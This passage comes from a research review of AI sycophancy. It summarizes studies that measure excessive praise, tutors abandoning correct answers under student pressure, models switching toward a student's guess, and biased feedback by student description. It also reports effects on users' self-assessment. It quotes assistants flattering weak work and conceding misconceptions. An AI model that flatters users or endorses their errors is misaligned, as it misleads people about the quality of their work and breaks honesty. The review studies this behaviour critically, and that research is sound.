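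Models also may not follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as an example, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the 2026 version of the spec either, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026).

### The case for encouraging first

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) want AI tutors to correct students even when the students resist, but they also present the case for a softer approach. They say strong correction can make some learners less engaged or less likely to persist. Feedback can make performance worse, and its effect depends on how the teacher delivers it. A tutor who softens a correction may be making a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and the student's feelings, since a beginner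 who gives up after harsh criticism won't benefit from the accurate advice that follows.

Defenders of this approach can also point out that being tactful isn't dishonest. A tutor who mentions the student's figure about teenage sleep before the missing counterargument has said nothing untrue, and many good teachers do the same.

The research on praise gives this argument some support, at least for preschoolers, but neither Corpus and Lepper nor Skipper and Douglas tested whether putting praise before criticism matters. Harsh feedback can do harm, but that doesn't show that an opening compliment prevents it. The argument also justifies only kind remarks that are true, such as telling the student "you can fix this in an afternoon" if she can, so it doesn't justify calling a weak argument strong.

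Kasneci and Kasneci largely accept this. They don't call a reply sycophantic just because it is warm or cautious. In their view, a tutor fails when it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception it should correct, after the student presses it to agree, for instance by saying "please don't tell me I'm wrong". They distinguish between training a model to satisfy students and training it to help them learn, since these goals can require different replies when the truth is unwelcome.

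One study tested whether AI tutors stay "kind-but-correct", using scenarios based on 360 misconceptions in six subjects, with different kinds of pressure and degrees of student confidence. Both models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes gave in. It was hard to measure how often, because giving in politely can look very much like good teaching, so the study also reported how often its two judges disagreed. The people who choose between replies during training face the same difficulty. If they can't tell a tactful correction from giving in, they may reward both, and a company that wanted only tact could end up with an assistant that also flatters.

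## How much do assistants praise, and what do they praise?

To tell whether an assistant overpraises people, a researcher has to judge how much praise their work deserved, not just count compliments, because praise for excellent work is accurate. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore compare the praise in a reply with the amount that seems warranted, given the quality of the work and the expected ability of the person who did it. They applied this measure to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

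### Scoring praise against merit

The calculation starts with the praise in the reply. GPT-5.4 reads the reply sentence by sentence, labels each sentence as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. Observed praise of each type is the sum of these ratings:

P = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Warranted praise depends on the quality of the work, V, and the expected ability of the user, E, which both run from 0 to 1:

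W = 3.2154 × σ(−1.3351 + 4.2306 × (V − E))

σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises as the work exceeds expectations but never goes above about 3.2 for any one type. The researchers chose the constants to fit their own judgments about which replies contained too much praise.

Excess praise is whatever is left over:

X = max(0, P − W)

A reply with less praise than the work warrants has an excess of 0, so too little praise carries no penalty. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses for the three types of praise.

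Suppose an assistant calls the student's essay on school hours, which deserves 4 out of 10, "a strong argument" with "a really insightful point" about sleep. Both remarks are outcome praise. If their strengths are 0.6 and 0.8, observed praise is 1.4. The table shows how the excess changes with the writer and the essay. Its values for V and E are invented.

| Writer and essay | V | E | Warranted | Excess |
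|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student, weak essay | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| A newspaper columnist, weak essay | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| A young child, weak essay | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 0 |
| The student, very good essay | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0 |

The third row shows that praise can be warranted without being accurate. The child's essay is as weak as the student's, and calling it "a strong argument" is just as false, but the score is 0 because most people would find the compliment appropriate for a child. Because the measure is based on whether praise suits the occasion, it will miss some praise that could mislead a person about how good their work is by an adult standard.

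The measure does predict which replies people find excessive. The researchers tested it on replies they had not used to choose its constants. Replies they had judged excessive scored higher than those they had not in about 92% of comparisons. Adding up the praise achieved 85%, and asking GPT-5.4 to judge the whole conversation achieved 70%. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than thirty years in the classroom, also judged replies without training in the method, and the measure matched their judgments 84% of the time. But the teachers agreed only moderately with each other (0.58, where 1 is perfect) and less with the researchers (0.45), so what counts as too much praise is partly subjective.

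### How often praise was excessive

The tests used simulated users, ranging from five-year-olds to professors. They submitted answers to maths, chemistry and economics questions, and half of the answers were wrong. They also gave reasons for moral choices, or presented impressive-sounding nonsense that they said they had come up with and thought profound. The tests covered 13,200 combinations of user, contribution and wording.

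Two of the researchers read 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's and 18.6% of Claude's. The rates depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | GPT-5.4, human judgment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| School maths | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
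| "Profound" statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |

In one example, a user introduced as a therapist defended a moral choice with little more than the claim that being there seemed better than walking away. Claude called this a "nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". Another user offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

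An assistant can usually work out the right answer to a chemistry question, and a wrong answer gives it little to praise. It can't check a moral argument in the same way, and almost any argument contains something it could call thoughtful. The student's essay is much closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, as are many other things people show assistants, such as business plans and short stories. The rate for "profound" statements may be less typical, because the user had told the assistant what compliment they hoped for.

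The automatic measure covered all four models and the full set of tests. It found excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning, 41.9% of Claude's and 67.7% of DeepSeek's. Claude's rate was 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. The next table gives the rates across all subjects and compares messages that contained only the user's contribution with messages that ended "What do you think?"

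| Model | Any praise | Excessive praise, by the automatic measure | Without the question | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The figures for any praise look high partly because "That's correct" counts as praise. GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% of the maths, chemistry and economics answers. Half of the answers in those subjects were right, so most of that praise may have just confirmed that an answer was correct.

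Asking "What do you think?" raised the rate of excessive praise in all four models, even though the contributions were the same. Claude gave slightly less praise overall when asked, but more of it was excessive. The researchers suggest that the models may treat the question as a request for reassurance. That would be bad for the student, because most people would ask for an honest opinion this way. One of the figures for GPT-5.4 is probably wrong, because its overall rate should be midway between the rates with and without the question, as it is for the other three models.

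These percentages do not measure how often real users get too much praise, and they depend on how the simulated users described themselves. Qwen overpraised in 36.2% of replies when users stated who they were ("I am a math professor"), but in 21.9% when it had to infer this from earlier conversation. Claude and DeepSeek overpraised more when they had to infer it. The contrast between subjects is more reliable than any single rate, because it appeared in both the human judgments and the automatic scores.

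### Mostly praise for the result

In all four models, most praise was outcome praise, and so was most excessive praise. The assistants told users that their answers were right or their arguments were strong much more often than they told users that they were clever or had worked hard.

Most of the classroom research therefore concerns kinds of praise that make up only a small part of what assistants say. Teachers who read it learn to replace "you're so smart" with "you worked hard", but an assistant could follow this advice perfectly and still say that every essay makes a strong argument. Kamins and Dweck's experiment is one of the few to include outcome praise, and the five- and six-year-olds in it reacted to outcome praise much as they did to process praise. That is mildly reassuring about how people cope with a later mistake, but it doesn't show whether false outcome praise misleads them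 about their work.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also classified the strongest compliment in each reply by the quality it praised. The most common quality was insight, meaning that the assistant called an idea deep, original or nuanced. This was the strongest compliment in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model. Praise for insight was also the most often excessive, in 17.2% to 43.0% of all replies, compared with 4.2% to 5.0% for praise of a completed task. Assistants therefore mostly exaggerated a quality that people have difficulty checking in their own ideas.

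Praise of ability was less common. In 8.1% to 15.0% of replies, the strongest compliment was about the user's competence or intelligence, as in "You clearly have strong reasoning skills". A regular user could therefore receive a fair amount of the type of praise that did the most harm in the experiments with children. Praise for learning or improvement was the strongest compliment in at most 2.1% of replies.

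The test design may explain some of this pattern. The simulated users submitted a finished answer or statement and usually didn't say how they had arrived at it, which left the assistant little process to praise. A student who described three rewrites might get a different mix of praise. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. The researchers' guidelines classify "Your answer is correct" as outcome praise, but their examples for the automatic rater classify "Yes, that's correct" as process praise.

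This scheme doesn't count encouragement as praise. "Don't worry, you'll get it next time!" and "You'll improve with practice" both score nothing, so an assistant could promise success to everyone who asked and still have an excess of 0. The results are therefore about unconditional praise, and there is no comparable measurement of how often assistants encourage people without grounds. The study had no real users, so the researchers did not measure any effect on them.

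### Praise that hardly follows merit

An assistant that overpraises everyone can still be informative if it praises good work more than bad. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested something close to this by sorting the replies into ten groups according to how much praise the interaction warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Observed praise rose by similar amounts for the other models, from 0.51 to 2.06 for Claude, from 0.81 to 2.28 for Qwen and from 1.29 to 3.06 for DeepSeek.

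The 200-fold comparison exaggerates the mismatch. The formula allows at most about 3.2 for each type of praise, so 8.12 must be the sum of separate allowances for person, process and outcome praise. A sentence can score at most 1, so an assistant would need at least nine sentences of the strongest possible praise to reach that total. Warranted praise is best understood as the most an assistant could give before people thought it was too much, and few users would want that much.

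The results for the lowest group are more worrying. These interactions warranted almost no praise, for example because an expert had got an easy question wrong, but GPT-5.4 gave them about ten times as much as they warranted. DeepSeek gave them more than two-thirds as much praise as GPT-5.4 gave the highest group.

For self-assessment, the important question is whether users could tell their better work from their worse by the praise it receives (its resolution). The results suggest that they could to some extent, because GPT-5.4's praise rose about fourfold from the lowest group to the highest. But the student might do worse than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the groups combine all subjects, and some of the increase probably comes from maths and chemistry, where a right answer earns a "That's correct" and a wrong one does not. Second, the groups reflect who the user was as well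 as how good the work was. A better test for the student would compare replies to good and bad essays by the same person, as in the earlier table of five essays. If the praise differed only slightly, she would have to notice the difference between, say, "a strong argument" and "a very strong argument" in replies she read weeks apart.

### Comments on students' work

Studies of feedback on coursework use real student work, but most test older models. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied GPT-4's comments on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students in Munich. GPT-4 was given the correct solutions. Of 276 hand-coded comments, 68% contained a remark such as "Well done!" or "Great!", but these remarks made up only 3% of the text. The researchers follow a standard classification and call them feedback on the "self", but most would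 be outcome praise or encouragement in this report's terms.

Students with full marks got these remarks far more often than students with none, so the praise was informative. This fits the contrast between chemistry and moral reasoning, since the exam questions had known answers. But the praise didn't always match the quality of the answer. GPT-4 told one student who had left out part of the answer "Good work" and, in the same sentence, reminded them to cover every part of the question. Students who gave identical correct answers also got different replies, some beginning with "Very good" and others only saying the task was solved correctly. The platform's instructions to GPT-4 called for "positive, motivating language" throughout, so the amount of praise may reflect the product more than the model.

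In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) gave seven models from 2024 the work of 35 groups of trainee teachers, each of which had redesigned a failed lesson. All seven models praised all 35 pieces, so a group could learn nothing about its work from the mere presence of praise (the likelihood ratio was exactly 1).

Every model also criticised the structure or approach of at least 74% of the pieces, and six of the seven gave specific advice on all of them. The models had also received a marking scheme and gave scores, which a group could use to judge how well it had done. Explicit corrections of errors appeared in only 0% to 14% of the feedback, but that category mostly covered slips of language or calculation, and the pieces may not have contained many. The coding recorded only whether each element was present, so one polite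 phrase counted as much as a paragraph of praise. GPT-4o, one of the seven models being assessed, did the coding.

Other studies found assistants that rarely praised. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, compared six models, most of them small or a few years old, with university writing teachers. Each model could see the whole essay but commented on one paragraph at a time. In the composition course, praise was the main point of no more than 0.2% of any model's comments at any stage of drafting. It was the main point of 27% of the instructor's comments on first drafts, 38% on revisions and 85% on final drafts, when there was presumably little left to fix.

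The instructor's praise also depended on the quality of the essay. Praise was the main point of 42% of comments on essays in the better half of the class and 27% of comments on the rest. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for a single comment, compared with 4 for the strict teacher imagined earlier. Even an expert's compliment was fairly weak evidence on its own, though students also got grades. These percentages exclude praise that leads into something else, such as the instructor's "great details, but how do all of these details and ideas work together".

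Newer models also favour correction when asked to help with revision. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared models' comments on particular passages in school essays with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Corrections appeared in 56% of the models' comments and 25% of the teachers'. Two small models that the researchers trained on the teachers' comments instead gave too much praise and asked too many questions, apparently without having learned when teachers praise.

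How much assistants praise seems to depend heavily on the request. They tend to praise when asked for an overall assessment or an opinion, but mostly suggest changes when asked for comments on a specific passage. A student who wants to know what is wrong with her essay might therefore do better to ask for corrections to each paragraph than to ask what the assistant thinks. The corrections wouldn't necessarily give her a better idea of how good the essay is, because the assistant would also find something to correct in an excellent one.

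### The same essay from a different student

Praise can also depend on what the assistant is told about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave the same 600 essays by thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds to four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They changed only a sentence describing the writer, such as "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and checked which words became more or less common in the feedback.

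The models gave more enthusiastic feedback to students described as unmotivated, with more words such as "great", "love", "interesting" and "let's", as in "Interesting start! Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point." They gave more critique to students described as motivated, with words such as "rephrasing", "clarity" and "grammatical". The twenty words most typical of feedback to unmotivated students made up about 5.8% of the feedback when the models had no description of the writer, about 10% when the description said the student was unmotivated, and under 7% when it said the student was motivated. Some of the twenty words, such as "explain" and "specific", are not praise, so the figures reflect a change of manner more than an amount of praise.

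Two students with identical essays would get different impressions of their work, and neither would know why. The unmotivated student would also miss criticism that could improve the essay. A teacher might still defend the difference as good judgment, since a discouraged student may need encouragement more than a note on grammar.

Descriptions of achievement had a different effect. Students described as exceeding academic standards got words such as "compelling" and "excellent", while those described as falling short got "unclear", "error" and "should". Under the formula for warranted praise, the second group should have received more praise for the same essay, because it is more impressive from a student who usually struggles. The models seem to have taken the description as evidence about the essay. An assistant that does this will repeat the school's existing judgment of its students,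 and a student who has just written her first good essay might not learn that it is good.

The AI feedback also varied with the student's described race, sex and disability. The word "powerful" was typical in feedback to students described as Black, and "love" was typical in feedback to girls. The researchers conclude that these students, and those described as having a learning disability, received more praise and less constructive criticism than comparison students. Corpus and Good describe a similar tendency among human teachers towards minority students. The effects on the AI feedback were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a name that suggested a student's race or sex. Most people don't state their race, sex or disability to an assistant, but a school's software might add such details to a student's request.

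### Agreeing with wrong answers

An assistant can also mislead people about their work by telling them that a wrong answer is right, even if it doesn't compliment them. The study of "kind-but-correct" tutoring by Kasneci and Kasneci measures this with a test called EduFrameTrap. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then presses the tutor to agree, with only the tutor's second response being scored.

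GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in about equally often (14.2% and 14.0% of the time), but their rates differed for some kinds of pressure. When students pleaded not to be told they were wrong, GPT-5.2 gave in 18.1% of the time and Claude 8.9%. When students defended the mistake with advanced terms that didn't apply at their level, GPT-5.2 gave in 7.7% of the time and Claude 17.9%. Appeals to authority, such as a student's class notes, worked about equally well on both. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2.

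The 14% rate depends a lot on who was judging. The two models, which also served as judges, disagreed about 14.1% of GPT-5.2's responses and 9.3% of Claude's. GPT-5.2 found no cases in which it had given in itself. It also passed most of the responses in which Claude had given in, so it was probably lenient in general and not only towards itself. The two authors then read all 530 disputed responses and decided that the tutor had given in on 520 of them.

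The true rate may be higher. The researchers checked 98 responses that both judges had passed and decided that the tutor had given in on ten. If the same proportion held for all the responses that passed, the overall rate would be about 23%. But the researchers had designed the test and may have been stricter than other teachers would be. The students were also simulated, and every one pressed the tutor to agree, which real students may seldom do. The results show that current tutors can be talked out of a correction, but they don't measure how often this happens in a classroom.

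Mentioning an answer can sway a model even without any pressure to agree. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions and sometimes added a student's guess, such as "Is it distance decay?" Compared with no guess, the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was up to 14.7 percentage points more accurate when the guess was right and up to 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The gap between right and wrong guesses was about 30 points, compared with about 8 for GPT-4o.

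When the models changed their answers, they usually switched to the one the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1-nano did so in 18.8% of cases and switched to some other answer in only 2.8%. GPT-4.1 switched to the student's answer in 6.2% of cases, and the older GPT-4o did so in 4.4%. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 64% without a hint, but when the student suggested C, it gave C a probability of 99%.

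A student who asks an assistant to check her work wants an independent opinion, and the more the assistant leans towards her guess, the less she learns from its agreement. Some leaning would be reasonable if students were usually right, because a guess would then be evidence about the answer. The models in this study had to reply with a single letter and could not work through the problem first, so models that reason before answering may be less influenced by a student's guess. A student can avoid this influence by asking the question without mentioning her answer, then comparing the two answers.

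## What do affirming assistants do to users' views of themselves?

Researchers tested flattery from computers decades before ChatGPT. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. Some received praise that supposedly reflected the quality of their work, others received praise after being told it had nothing to do with their work, and the rest received plain feedback. People who knew the praise was unrelated to their work still rated their own performance higher than people who received no praise. They also felt better and thought more highly of the computer, much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

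Unconditional praise is equally likely whether someone does well or badly, so by Bayes's rule it should have left these self-ratings unchanged. The result suggests that people can know praise is empty and still fail to discount it. But with about fourteen people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Participants also rated themselves soon after the compliments, when a good mood might have raised all their answers.

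In a 2006 study, Punya Mishra repeated Wulf-Uwe Meyer's experiment on praise for easy successes, with a computer giving the praise. Mishra cites the study in *AI's Honey Trap* (2024), a post about flattering chatbots. People tended to take the computer's praise at face value and were less inclined than Meyer's adults to wonder what it implied about their ability. If that is still true, praise from an assistant is less likely to backfire than praise from a teacher, and more likely to raise users' opinions of themselves.

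People usually expect an affirming assistant to make users think too highly of themselves. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), repeated and excessive flattery from AI can lead to overconfidence and unrealistic self-assessments. Testing this is complicated because an assistant can use a warm tone, compliment users, agree with them and mention only the facts on their side, all at the same time. Researchers have tested different combinations of these behaviors and asked people to judge different things about themselves.

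### Smarter than average

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), short conversations with sycophantic chatbots led participants to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs of the three experiments, which involved 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude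 and Gemini and tested one-sided facts and validation separately.

A chat about gun control can't make anyone more intelligent, so if people who had one with a flattering chatbot rate their intelligence higher than similar people who did not, the difference is a bias. The bias also seems to have spread well beyond the topic of the chat, since agreement about a policy is little evidence of a person's empathy. But people rated themselves soon after the chat, and their ratings may partly reflect the pleasure of being agreed with. The researchers did not test anyone's intelligence, so the results can't show whether people became worse at judging it.

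The sycophantic chatbots also had instructions to affirm people, which ordinary assistants do not. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the chatbots without special instructions had no effect on participants' political attitudes.

A longer study found much less change in self-ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had twelve sessions in which they talked about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions about tone. A control group had no conversations.

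The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Even so, people who had used the sycophantic version for three weeks did not rate themselves reliably higher, relative to the average person, than people who had used the neutral one (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p = .263). They rated themselves slightly higher relative to particular people in their lives, but this difference was not significant either (0.11 standard deviations, p = .080). Intellectual humility, or how readily people accept that they may be wrong, hardly differed between the groups.

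The study detected no effect, but with about 340 people in each group, it could easily have missed one of a tenth of a standard deviation, though it would probably have detected one of three-tenths. People can feel that an assistant thinks well of them without coming to think much better of themselves. In a separate experiment by the same team, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it 0.73 standard deviations higher for esteem support, which meant validation and recognition of their strengths.

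The two teams' results may differ for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-ratings at the end of three weeks, when a brief lift might have faded. Their users talked about their own questionable decisions, whereas Rathje's defended political opinions, and it may be easier to feel clever after defending an opinion. There is little evidence so far that small boosts from an assistant add up over time. But three weeks is short compared with a school year, and the assistant remembered nothing between sessions.

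The sycophantic version did affect how people saw their relationships. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and their willingness to ask the assistant for advice was closer to their willingness to ask friends and family. This could matter for self-assessment if they consulted less with friends who would have told them the truth, though the study did not test that.

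### Being in the right

Affirmation had larger effects on how people judged their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict based on a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

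| Experiment | People | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

One point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation about an event that participants remembered themselves. It also appeared in their letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

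The imagined conflicts come close to a test of accuracy. In every one, Reddit users had judged the original poster to be in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right after an approving reply had moved away from the consensus. A Reddit vote is a weaker standard than a mark scheme, but the voters had no stake in the conflict. The real conflicts had no outside verdict, so some participants who became more certain that they were right may have been right.

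It is hard to tell how much of the gap came from approval because the experiments had no neutral reply. The gap combines the effect of being told you behaved well with the effect of being told you behaved badly. If one student is told that her essay is strong, another is told that an equally good essay is weak, and their ratings of their own work differ by three points, the praise might account for all of that difference or none of it. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

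In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which Cheng's experiments had not done. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This may mean that much of the effect in Cheng's experiments came from criticism making people more contrite. It may also mean that users took the neutral chatbot's lack of criticism as approval, so that both groups felt somewhat affirmed. The two teams also measured different things. Cheng's team measured how much people felt they were in the right, which can increase without their blaming the other person more.

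If people treat the absence of criticism as praise, an assistant that stops complimenting weak essays but still doesn't mention their faults might leave students just as confident as before.

### Mistakes that stay in place

Affirmation can also leave people with false beliefs about a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a chatbot that tended to support users' misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. The researchers tried to make the chatbots behave alike when a user had made no mistake.

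Students took a true-or-false quiz about the task before and after using each chatbot. Their understanding improved less with the agreeable one, especially where they had started with a mistaken belief, and their programs performed worse. Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. The sample was small, but every student used both chatbots, so differences in ability between students can't explain the gap.

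A student who keeps a wrong idea because an assistant endorsed it will probably overrate her next work, since she will not see the error in it. This is an inference, because Bo and colleagues did not ask students to predict their quiz scores or how well their programs would perform.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured both certainty and error. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to one designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

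The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. People who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the choices to move further apart. Even lopsided advice seems to have included something people had not thought of. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning and the choices were no longer closer together, but people still did not become more extreme than those who had decided alone.

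The results on certainty are more relevant to self-assessment. After making a decision, people rated how sure they were that their answer was close to the best one. In tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax estimate, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised certainty by 0.14. Because people also became more accurate, at least some of their extra certainty was justified. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

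We would expect more confidence and less improvement if affirmation made people overconfident, but the evidence is still indirect. Conlon and Schwardmann analysed certainty and error separately and did not test whether the people who were surest of their answers were more often right. If people started out underconfident, some of the added certainty might even have made them better calibrated. Participants also judged individual answers, not their skill at tax or investment.

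### Warm words or favourable facts?

Several of these teams tried to find out which part of affirmation influences users, and most of their results point to the content of a reply more than its tone. In the first of Cheng's experiments, half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and approving replies had much the same effect in either style.

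Rathje's third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for the increase in certainty and in extreme attitudes, whereas validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern when they rated each of their chatbots for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people stayed with their initial leaning, and flattery predicted it least well. In the number puzzle described earlier, Batista and Griffiths found that people became more confident when they saw examples chosen to fit their guesses.

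These results make sense if people take an assistant's tone as politeness but treat the facts it gives as evidence, even when those facts are selected. Bo's corrective chatbot could open with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions", and students still learned more from it than from the agreeable one.

None of Cheng's comparisons tested praise for a user's work, so they don't show that such praise is harmless. The warm replies mimicked emotion, informality and personal connection, and a reply can do all of this without rating anyone's work. "Strong argument" is a claim about the essay, so it is part of a reply's content, even when the tone is cold.

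The other two results are also weaker evidence about praise than they appear. In Rathje's experiment, the reported split between the effects of validation and facts covers people's certainty about politics, but not their higher self-ratings on intelligence and empathy. Validation seems a more likely cause of those ratings than facts about gun control, but that is a guess. Conlon and Schwardmann did not vary flattery separately from agreement and supporting arguments, since all three increased together in their more sycophantic chatbot. In most of the tasks, people also had not produced anything an assistant could praise.

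When people do have their own work in front of them, positive words alone may affect how competent they feel. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a marketing job. Three days later, the writers received harsh criticism generated by GPT-4 and a randomly assigned overall rating, either high or low. For half of them, the feedback ended with a summary that restated the criticism in positive terms.

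Writers who received the summary felt more competent and more in control, and considered the feedback fairer, although the criticism was the same. They did not put significantly more effort into revising. A low rating did increase effort, even though it had nothing to do with the letter. Writers' confidence in their writing in general fell whether or not they received a summary. The researchers did not compare any of these judgements with the quality of the letters, so we can't tell whether the writers who felt more competent were overestimating themselves or recovering from criticism that was too harsh.

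Together with the experiment by Fogg and Nass, this suggests that arguments and examples seem to matter more than kind words when people decide what to think about a policy or a puzzle, but that kind words may be enough when they judge how well they have done. Perhaps kind words are enough there because most people have few other clues to the quality of their own work. Only two small experiments, with very different designs, support the claim about how people judge their own work.

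A warm tone could also have indirect effects, such as making people more likely to accept a wrong answer or to return to an assistant that also flatters them.

### Do people notice?

People could protect themselves by discounting an assistant that agrees with everyone, but only if they recognise it. The evidence on whether they do looks contradictory. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire about how sycophantic a chatbot seems, people easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. Their average ratings differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. The gap was almost as large for uncritical agreement alone (2.2) and for excessive eagerness to please (1.9), but much smaller for excitement (0.5).

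Yet 71% of the students in Bo's experiment said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both equally helpful and reliable. Participants in Cheng's research considered sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026). Rathje and colleagues found that people thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased.

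People may notice that an assistant agrees with them without seeing anything wrong with the agreement. Someone who believes she is right will expect an objective adviser to agree. The questionnaire asked about sycophancy directly, while Bo's students were busy trying to make a program work. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on Cheng's study, told Stanford that users know AI models flatter people but don't realise that the flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

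In Cheng's second experiment, approving replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Telling people that a reply came from AI made them trust it less and rate it as lower in quality, but it did not reduce the effect of approval. The people in Fogg and Nass's experiment also knew they should ignore the praise, and their self-ratings rose anyway. Labelling an assistant as prone to flattery might therefore help less than one would hope.

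### Self-ratings and marks

To test whether an assistant's praise distorts self-assessment, a researcher would vary how much the assistant praises people's work, keep the rest of the feedback the same, and compare people's opinions of their own work with an independent mark. No published experiment seems to do all of this, though several come close.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people write two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery of headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a first draft alone, received at least two rounds of feedback from a version of GPT-5.4-mini, and submitted a final draft. One version had instructions to be accurate and skip unnecessary praise, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Another model then marked every draft from 0 to 5, with no information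 about which version the writer had used.

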